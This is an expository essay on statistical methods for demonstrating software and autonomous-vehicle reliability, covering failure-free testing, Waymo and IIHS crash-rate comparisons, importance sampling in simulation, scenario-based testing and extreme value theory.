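Strigini and Littlewood advise customers and suppliers to agree in advance on the statistical method and the confidence level. Otherwise, a supplier whose system fails can propose a different test. Extending a failure-free test to allow for one failure raises the chance of passing by only a few percentage points for a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Discarding each failed test and starting again does more harm, because the same system then has a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 attempts.

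Repairs make this harder to spot. Each repaired version rightly gets a new count, but if the repairs achieve nothing, a supplier who makes enough of them will eventually have a version that passes by luck. The same can happen to a developer who tests many trained policies and keeps one that passes. An assessor therefore needs to know about every test, including those that failed.

### "Proven in use"

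Developers would often prefer to rely on an existing operating record. In a *proven in use* argument, they claim that software is reliable enough for a new safety function because it has run for a long time without failing. Annex D to part 7 of IEC 61508 gives guidelines for such claims, with a table of the failure-free hours needed for each of the standard's grades of reliability, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

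The table in Annex D requires more hours than the zero-failure formula because it uses the strictest failure rate in each grade. SIL 3, for example, allows a continuously running function fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 30 million hours for this, but the table gives 300 million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) prints a copy of the table in which SIL 1 needs fewer hours for 99% confidence than for 95%, which is impossible.

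Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. This is more than three times what the formula requires, but they do not think the client can simply put that number into the formula. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so one run lasts from start-up to shutdown, and its input is the whole timed sequence of events in between. Such a sequence will almost never occur twice, so the log provides little evidence about future sequences. The runs may not be independent either. The Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so traces of one run can carry over into the next.

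Two of their other examples concern conditions missing from the log. Some software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail in the new use despite its perfect record. In the other example, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but it soon stopped working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer.

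Ladkin and Littlewood's rule that the old and new profiles must be identical is stricter than necessary for a modest claim. If the inputs that trigger the maintenance mode arrive once in a million demands, they hardly affect a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. But if they arrive once in a million hours, they alone cause ten times as many failures as SIL 3 allows.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistical approach more generally. They imagine a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Another program, which mishandles 29 February, could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. They conclude that treating runs as independent trials with a constant chance of failure is "fundamentally flawed" for most software.

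Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, replied that these were examples of misuse. Software that depends on the date needs a proper sample of dates. A tester who drew them at random would have a 95% chance of trying 29 February within about 4,400 runs. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise argued that the examples violate the conditions of the model they were meant to refute. Littlewood and Strigini thought the model suits reactor protection systems, where demands may be a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system at Sizewell B failed on no more than one demand in 1,000. I think the reply succeeds for systems like that one, but it helps the client with the operating system much less, because nobody designed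 the logs as a sample.

New tests avoid many of the problems with old logs, because the tester chooses the inputs and checks the outputs. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that such tests are sometimes quite practical. Ashmore tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases per second on each processor core. One core would need four hours to run the 4.61 million tests that support a claim of one failure in a million demands at 99% confidence. For a program with 27 bits of input, a 32-core machine could try all 134 million possibilities in under four hours, so no statistical inference would be needed. Most of the time went on checking the answers, since the algorithm alone could run about a million cases a second.

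Ashmore accepts that this will not work for all software. A continuously running system would need 4.61 million hours of testing for the equivalent hourly claim, which he considers barely plausible, and the tests cannot reveal mistakes in the requirements. But where a failure probability is available, it can change what engineers decide to improve. In his example, an accident happens if a single part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part fails one time in 100,000 and the backup one time in 100. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will work on the single part first. But if the evidence supports only one failure in 100 for the program, and the program and backup fail independently, both will fail one time in 10,000. They are then ten times as likely as the single part to cause the accident, so the engineers should improve them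 first.

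## Automated vehicles: the miles needed and the miles driven

Kalra and Paddock estimated in 2016 that automated vehicles would need hundreds of millions to billions of test miles. They asked three questions, and the highest mileage they calculated for deaths is about 40 times the lowest, so it matters which question a quoted figure refers to.

### Matching, measuring and beating human drivers

Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula, with miles in place of demands, to calculate how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A failure here can mean a death, an injury or a crash. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. Their hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per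 hour, would cover about 22 million miles a year and need 12.5 years. Even 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, would take 64 million miles. Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

A real fleet will have failures, so its developer may want to measure the failure rate and not just put a ceiling on it. If the fleet has $x$ failures in $n$ miles, the estimated rate is $x/n$. Luck alone moves a count of $x$ by about $\sqrt{x}$ in either direction, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that far. To get within a fraction $\delta$ of the true rate $\lambda$, the developer therefore needs

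$$x = \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2 \text{ failures, or } n = \frac{x}{\lambda} \text{ miles}$$

Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, whatever the rate is. At the death rate of human drivers, the test fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Safer cars are harder to measure because they must drive farther to record the same number of deaths, and a fleet with half that death rate would have to drive twice as far.

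Policymakers mostly want to know whether the cars are safer than people. Let $\lambda_H$ be the human rate and $\lambda$ the fleet's lower one. Kalra and Paddock allowed a 5% chance of declaring a fleet safer when it is only as good as human drivers. They also asked for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. In a normal distribution these two requirements correspond to multipliers of 1.645 and 0.842, which gives

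$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_H-\lambda}\right)^2$$

For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, this comes to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Dropping the power requirement cuts the distance to 5 billion miles, but if the fleet really is 20% safer, the test then has only an even chance of showing it.

Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, and the miles shrink in proportion.

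| Question, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Why a larger improvement needs fewer miles

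The 11 billion miles apply only to a fleet that is 20% safer. If the fleet has a fraction $A$ fewer failures than human drivers, the last formula becomes

$$n = \frac{6.19\,(1-A)}{A^2\lambda_H}$$

Because the improvement $A$ is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the distance needed. Suppose human drivers would average 100 deaths over some distance. A count of that size typically varies by about ten by chance, so a fleet that averages 80 deaths can usually be distinguished from human drivers, but one that averages 95 usually cannot.

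| Fewer failures than human drivers | Miles to show it for deaths | Miles to show it for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 3 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | 161 million |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 25 million |
| 80% | 580 million | 8 million |

The first two rows use the formula. The last two come directly from the Poisson distribution, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that needs more than about 30 failures. For an 80% improvement in the death rate, the formula would give 177 million miles, fewer than even a fleet with no deaths would need.

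Kalra and Paddock pointed out that a more lenient standard would also take less driving to test. A regulator could, for instance, accept cars shown to be no more than 20% worse than human drivers. If the cars were in fact 20% better, the gap to detect would double, and the miles needed would fall from 11 billion to about 2.8 billion.

### What one fleet has driven

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. In its previous release, Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million through the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in three months. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would have needed more than two years to drive that far.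 Even at Waymo's pace, reaching 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 more years.

Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports and traffic estimates from the counties where it operates. The benchmark excludes freeways, counts only passenger vehicles, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's own cars drive most. Waymo reports its results as percentages and differences, and the counts below are calculated from those. The last column is calculated as if the human benchmark were known exactly.

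| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Smallest reduction the count supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 80% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 78% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 87% |

For injuries, then, the fleet has driven many times the miles needed to demonstrate so large an improvement. Kalra and Paddock worried that uncertainty in the human rate would increase the required mileage further. Waymo responds that this uncertainty hardly matters once the human sample is much larger than the fleet's. In its example, comparing 34 airbag crashes over 71 million Waymo miles with human driving gives almost the same interval whether the human sample covers 100 million miles or trillions. This resolves the concern about sampling error in the benchmark, but the benchmark could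 still be the wrong one to use.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They had to deal with a mismatch between the records for automated cars and those for human drivers. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of automated cars to report almost any contact, while few human drivers would call the police about minor incidents such as one in these reports, in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

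The three researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes and, to be cautious, counted every "maybe" as a "yes". Waymo cars with no human driver were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06 per million miles, so the Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

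Some of the smaller categories contain too few crashes to draw much of a conclusion from. Waymo cars collided with cyclists three times, a rate 19% above the human rate, but the interval around that estimate runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

### Differences between cities

The table shows the IIHS figures for all police-reportable crashes beside Waymo's later figures for injury crashes. Rates are per million miles, with the Waymo fleet first and human drivers second in each pair.

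| City | Police-reportable crashes, to end of 2024 | Difference | Injury crashes, to June 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | −76% | 0.56 and 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | −35% | 0.67 and 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | −71% | 0.86 and 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | +3% | 0.52 and 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | – | – | 0.81 and 6.44 | −87% |

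In the earlier data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers. This figure is based on two crashes in just over half a million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With one fewer crash, the result would have been a 48% reduction. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the data no longer show an increase.

San Francisco is more troubling, because the two sources give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo estimates 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate, while Teoh and colleagues average over the wider urban area. Waymo's weighting is fairer in principle, since a robotaxi that works downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown.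 But the gap shows how much a reported reduction in crashes can depend on the benchmark.

A sceptic could compare Waymo's own injury rate for all five cities, 0.67, with the IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.49. This comparison omits the correction and the weighting, which both favour Waymo, and still gives 55% fewer injury crashes. The intervals around 82% therefore greatly understate the uncertainty about the size of the improvement, although there is no serious doubt that Waymo's rate is lower.

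### Deaths and fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts deaths, but a single fleet's record usually counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and three people die, that is one fatal crash, two vehicles and three deaths. Analysts should therefore compare the fleet with the rate at which human-driven vehicles are involved in fatal crashes.

The choice of what to count makes a large difference. According to Waymo, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but the average vehicle was in 3.3 crashes per million miles it drove. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved. Comparing a fleet's own crash rate with that benchmark would make a fleet with an average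 rate look nearly twice as dangerous as average. The confidence bounds also assume a Poisson distribution, which fits crashes better than deaths. Deaths do not follow it because several people can die in one crash.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles with human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. A failure-free test against this benchmark would take about 136 million miles instead of 275 million. They found no fatal crash involving an automated car in 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

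Two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars are known to have occurred by June 2026. In January 2025 a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the second crash in *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of the company's crash reports. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car, and died in hospital.

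Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, because it has not driven far enough for a significant result. But its category of serious injury or death contains only three crashes, so at most three can have been fatal, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. (It leaves a crash out of the category until it has the report.)

With two fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound is 6.30 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. With three crashes the bound would be 2.9, and with none it would have been 1.1. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance, so two is encouraging, but the bound is still slightly above the human rate of 2.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

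Such a narrow miss also shows why analysts have to fix the end date of a comparison in advance. With two fatal crashes, the fleet would meet the standard at 286 million miles. If it kept up its spring pace and had no more fatal crashes, it reached that distance near the end of July 2026. On 7 August, in Dallas, an SUV hit a man crossing the street and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which also struck him. He died. Counting that crash raises the required distance to 352 million miles. An analyst free to choose the end date could have announced a significant result in late July that no longer held two weeks later.

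### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how humans actually drive and how well a human could drive, and consider both legitimate standards. Waymo defends the average because it shows the effect of replacing today's driving, and adds that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. Newer equipment explains little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo's cars and human drivers. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

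US officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, and Waymo raises its injury crash rate for human drivers to account for this. The national estimate may not fit individual cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo applies no correction to airbag crashes, which also show an 82% reduction.

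A robotaxi between passengers has nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers the injury rate. But empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 something ran into it from a different direction. Only four were cases of mixed or unclear fault in which the Waymo was directly involved. The other crashes should still count, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. They also suggest that rear-end crashes are hard to reduce further. Waymo's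 airbag crashes at intersections are 95% below the benchmark, but its rear-end airbag crashes are only 41% below it.

**Crashes without contact.** One of the two remaining crashes in that review began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use. The Waymo stopped in the right-hand lane, and an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because no vehicle touched the Waymo. The company replies that police data also omit vehicles that were not touched, so both sides of the comparison follow the same rule. The rule is consistent, but if automated cars stop in dangerous places more often than human drivers do, the comparison will not show the crashes this causes when nothing touches the stopped car.

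The 271 million miles combine many versions of the driving software. A strict assessor would restart the count with each new version, as some nuclear assessors do. Waymo objects that this would leave too few miles per version for a reliable comparison, and notes that researchers studying emergency braking also pool versions. Whether Waymo is right depends on the severity of the crashes being compared. A version used for three months at the recent pace would cover about 50 million miles, in which human drivers would have about 11 crashes with serious injury or death. If the new version had none, its record alone would show a reduction of at least 72% in such crashes. But human drivers would have only one fatal crash over the same distance, so any comparison of deaths has to pool versions.

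The pooled record also gives little information about dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025 to correct this. In November 2026 the federal regulator began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after Waymo finished the repair.

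**New places.** Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles compared with 1.95 to 6.71. This gives some reason to expect similar results in the next city, if it resembles the first five. None of those five cities has much snow, and the comparison covers only surface streets. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo to suspend freeway driving after its cars drove through a construction zone and one tried to overtake a police car that was slowing traffic. If a new city's benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's true rate is 80% lower, two million miles of driving will probably show an improvement. Showing an improvement in serious injuries would take about 30 million miles.

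### Evidence that came after release

None of this contradicts Kalra and Paddock, who said that test driving could not establish safety *before* the cars went into public use. Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, the year it opened its service to the public there. Even if there had been no injury crashes in those miles, the 95% upper bound on the injury crash rate would have been about 40 per million miles, about 30 times the human rate that Teoh and colleagues later found in the city.

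The decision to release the cars therefore had to rest on other grounds. Waymo says it uses a safety case to judge whether a version is safe enough before release, then checks that judgement against the crash record. Kalra and Paddock recommended that regulators take a similar approach, starting with pilot studies and revising the rules as evidence came in. Under this approach, passengers and other road users in the early years bear a risk that nobody has yet measured.

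### What road rules ask for

Road regulators have not required the full statistical demonstration. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles comes closest to setting a numerical target. A manufacturer has to show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven transport. The regulation suggests one death in ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but lets the manufacturer justify another measure. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 750 million miles without a death, nearly three times what Waymo has driven. Approval depends instead on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and safety evidence, on track and road tests, and on reports from service.

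UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In situations such as another car cutting in, a collision counts as preventable if a careful human driver could have prevented it. The regulation sets no limit on deaths per hour or per mile. UN regulators have since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the maker and monitoring in service.

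Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with the average for human drivers, which includes careless ones. But the Act does not define the standard numerically, and nobody has a crash rate for careful and competent drivers to compare a fleet with.

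The United States relies most heavily on crash reporting. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which set no required crash rate for automated driving. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving. An amendment in June 2025 raised the reporting threshold for minor damage, bringing it closer to the level at which human drivers must call the police. The agency can act on a single report. NHTSA (2026) opened a defect investigation based on one crash, in which a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

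Crash reports alone do not give a failure rate, because the federal order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Because other operators publish little or no mileage data, Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers. They want regulators to require mileage figures broken down by month, location and whether a human was supervising.

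## Shortening the test with simulation and rare-event sampling

Developers who cannot drive enough miles before release can simulate them instead. Simulated miles are cheap and harm nobody, but simulating traffic just as it occurs is still too slow for the strictest targets. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, $n$ trials produce about $np$ failures, give or take $\sqrt{np}$. The relative standard error of the estimated probability is therefore

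$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Getting this down to 10% takes 100 failures, or $100/p$ trials. For a failure probability of one in 100 million, that is 10 billion trials. (The zero-failure formula needs only $3/p$ because it sets an upper bound and does not measure $p$.)

### Importance sampling

The delivery robot described earlier meets an icy ramp once in 10,000 episodes and fails in one in ten of those episodes. Plain sampling would take 10 million episodes to measure that failure probability of $10^{-5}$ with a 10% standard error. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous condition more common in the test, then corrects for this by weighting each result by the probability of its conditions in use divided by their probability in the test.

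Suppose the tester runs 2,000 episodes and puts an icy ramp in half of them. Each icy episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each ordinary one has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. Around 100 of the icy episodes end in failure, and their weights add up to 0.02. Dividing that by 2,000 gives the correct failure rate, $10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need a test 5,000 times longer to reach the same precision.

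The same test can also give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the robot also blocks a fire exit once in 10,000 ordinary episodes, a failure nobody considered when designing the test. The true failure probability is then $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, 11 times the estimate. But there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 ordinary episodes include no blocked exit, in which case the tester will still report $10^{-5}$ with a standard error of 10%. The standard error is calculated only from failures that occurred in the test, so it doesn't account for kinds of failure the test missed.

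Statisticians call importance sampling unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repeated tests is correct. That holds even here, because about one test in ten would include a blocked exit, whose large weight would push that test's estimate far too high and offset the underestimates from the others. A tester who runs the test once will usually get an underestimate. If the test leaves out all ordinary episodes, even the average is wrong.

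### The dense reinforcement learning study

Traffic is much harder to reweight than icy ramps because a single drive involves thousands of decisions by other drivers. If $s_k$ is the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do next, the weight of a whole drive is

$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $P$ is the probability in real traffic and $q$ the probability in the test. Small changes multiply quickly. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 300 steps gives a weight of 2.6 trillion, so a few freak drives can dominate the result.

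*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to alter very few of these decisions. The simulated vehicles follow models of recorded human driving until a crash becomes possible within about a second. The most threatening vehicle may then make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test, with a probability set by a neural network. For all other decisions, the ratio is 1 and doesn't affect the weight.

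The network was trained by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a score. The score was lower for crashes that carried large weights, because large weights make the estimate noisy. Most simulated driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from, so Feng and colleagues made the training data "dense" by cutting out the uneventful steps, more than 99% of the total, and joining up the rest. In a related task, where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress but the dense version succeeded.

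The table shows how many test drives it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic takes about 30 crashes.

| Test | Drives in ordinary traffic | Drives with the method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
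| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real car drove among simulated vehicles that its software treated as real.

To check the method, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives on the two-lane highway in ordinary traffic. The car crashed about once in six million drives. In the altered traffic it crashed about once in 300, but after weighting, the two crash rates agreed, as did the breakdowns by type and severity. They also tried a version in which the network learned from the same altered traffic it was producing. Although crashes became increasingly frequent during training, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

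This was a careful check of the sampling method, but it compared one simulation with another. Feng and colleagues argue that the simulator's crash rate represents the real one because they built the traffic from recorded driving. However, they modelled mainly two of the six layers that engineers use to describe a driving scenario: the shape of the road and the vehicles moving on it. They left out weather and temporary roadworks, among other things.

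### Work since then

Recordings of normal driving contain hardly any crashes, so simulated drivers that copy them may crash at the wrong rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, much of the same group (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added human errors to the simulated drivers' behavior. At each simulation step, a driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest road users for a while. The researchers then adjusted the error rates until the mix of crashes resembled real crash statistics.

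*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that the simulated traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers had tuned the traffic to crash statistics, which makes the match less impressive. The match also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

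They used the traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The test ran about 3,500 laps of a small test town in 936 hours on several cloud servers. At that pace, 10 billion laps would take around 300,000 years, so testing a very safe car would require a faster method than plain simulation. Testing Autoware did not, because it crashed so often that plain simulation would have reached a 10% standard error in about 33,000 miles. This result therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works on a car as safe as a human driver.

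Search methods have the most difficulty with systems that almost never fail. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues tested commercial self-driving truck software by adding errors to the truck's estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting in front of it. In 2,000 simulations with random errors, the truck never crashed. They then tried two methods that learn which errors are dangerous. The first caused a crash in 95% of 300 runs, but nearly always in the same way and with quite unlikely errors. The second caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but these were more varied and involved more plausible errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, and the researchers attributed the other five to its planning software.

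Warner and colleagues did not turn these crashes into a failure rate. The random sensor errors they simulated represented the worst that a sensor specification would allow, because measuring the errors of real sensors is expensive. They reason that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This holds only if real errors also resemble the simulated ones in other ways, such as how long they last, because a small error that persists for several seconds could be more dangerous than a large momentary one.

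Language models suit importance sampling unusually well because testers can calculate the weights exactly. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a known probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make an unsafe version of a model by changing its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the original would give a harmful answer once in a billion tries and the unsafe version once in 100, each appearance of that answer counts as one ten-millionth of a failure.

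Here the tester samples from the real product's own probabilities, without a simulator. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses the same principle and, like the earlier method, estimates the risk for one prompt at a time. An overall failure rate also depends on which prompts people send. If the unsafe version hardly ever gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original could give, the estimate will be too low, as with the blocked fire exits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends scoring such methods with separate penalties for underestimates, which can hide real failures, and overestimates, which waste auditors' time.

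### Scenario-based testing

Many developers use *scenario-based testing*, in which testers list situations such as cut-ins, left turns and pedestrians crossing, then run several versions of each in simulation or on a track. Autoware avoided every collision in six of the 14 situations that Liu and colleagues tried. The cut-in test had 36 versions, chosen to give 95% confidence that the car can handle cut-ins.

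Liu and colleagues' 95% confidence level depends on their assumption that a car which passes one version would also pass similar ones, so it means something different from the 95% in the zero-failure formula. Software often violates this assumption. In their own simulations, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to it, so a test with slightly different positions would have missed the fault.

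Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that the practice has no good answers to four questions: when to stop testing, how much risk remains, whether it improves safety more than random driving does, and how errors in the simulator affect the result. They point out that covering every type of scenario does not give a failure rate. If scenarios of type $i$ make up a fraction $w_i$ of real driving, and the car fails in a fraction $\theta_i$ of them, the overall failure probability per scenario is

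$$\theta = \sum_i w_i \theta_i$$

so the tester needs to know how often each type occurs, as well as how the car performs in it.

Their model also shows that neither approach always finds faults faster. Suppose a tester can run 10,000 tests and has a list of 100 scenario types. The tester can either draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real driving, or run 100 tests of each type. The table compares the two methods for two imaginary faults.

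| Fault | Failures it causes in use | Chance of finding it at random | Chance with 100 tests per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1% of cases of a type that makes up 0.01% of driving | 1 in a million scenarios | 1% | 63% |
| In 0.1% of cases of a type that makes up 20% of driving | 1 in 5,000 scenarios | 86% | 10% |

Scenario-based testing is far better at finding the first fault, but the second fault causes 200 times as many failures. A developer could therefore fix many faults found this way and hardly change the failure rate.

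Counting scenarios can also exaggerate how much a test covers. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set in which only four scenarios were distinct. Another 48 differed from these only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A tester can also estimate the chance of a collision from less serious events. *Subset simulation*, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* also covers, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If one run in ten brings a robot within two metres of a person, one in ten of those brings it within one metre, and so on for six steps ending in a collision, the probability of a collision is one in a million. The tester starts each step from runs that reached the previous one, so a few thousand runs can be enough. But a robot that fails to see someone at all may go straight from a normal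 run to a collision, and the early steps would give little sign of this.

Nobody can restart real traffic from a near miss, so analysts of recorded traffic extrapolate instead. They use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a set of data. As *NsBM-GAT* (2025) explains, they either take the worst event from each block of time or take every event beyond some threshold. With the threshold method, the standard assumption is that the chance of exceeding the threshold by more than $y$, given that an event exceeds it at all, is

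$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the typical size of the excess and $\xi$ sets the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. When $\xi$ is negative, no event can exceed a certain limit.

Small errors in the shape have a large effect. Suppose a robot passes within 50 cm of a person in one episode in 1,000, and $\sigma$ is 5 cm. To hit the person, the robot would have to come another 50 cm closer.

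| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that a near miss is a collision | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish between these three rows. With 10,000, it would fall to 0.01, and the estimated collision rate would be accurate to within a factor of about two. That would take 10 million episodes, still far fewer than the 66 million needed to demonstrate a rate of one collision in 22 million with a failure-free test.

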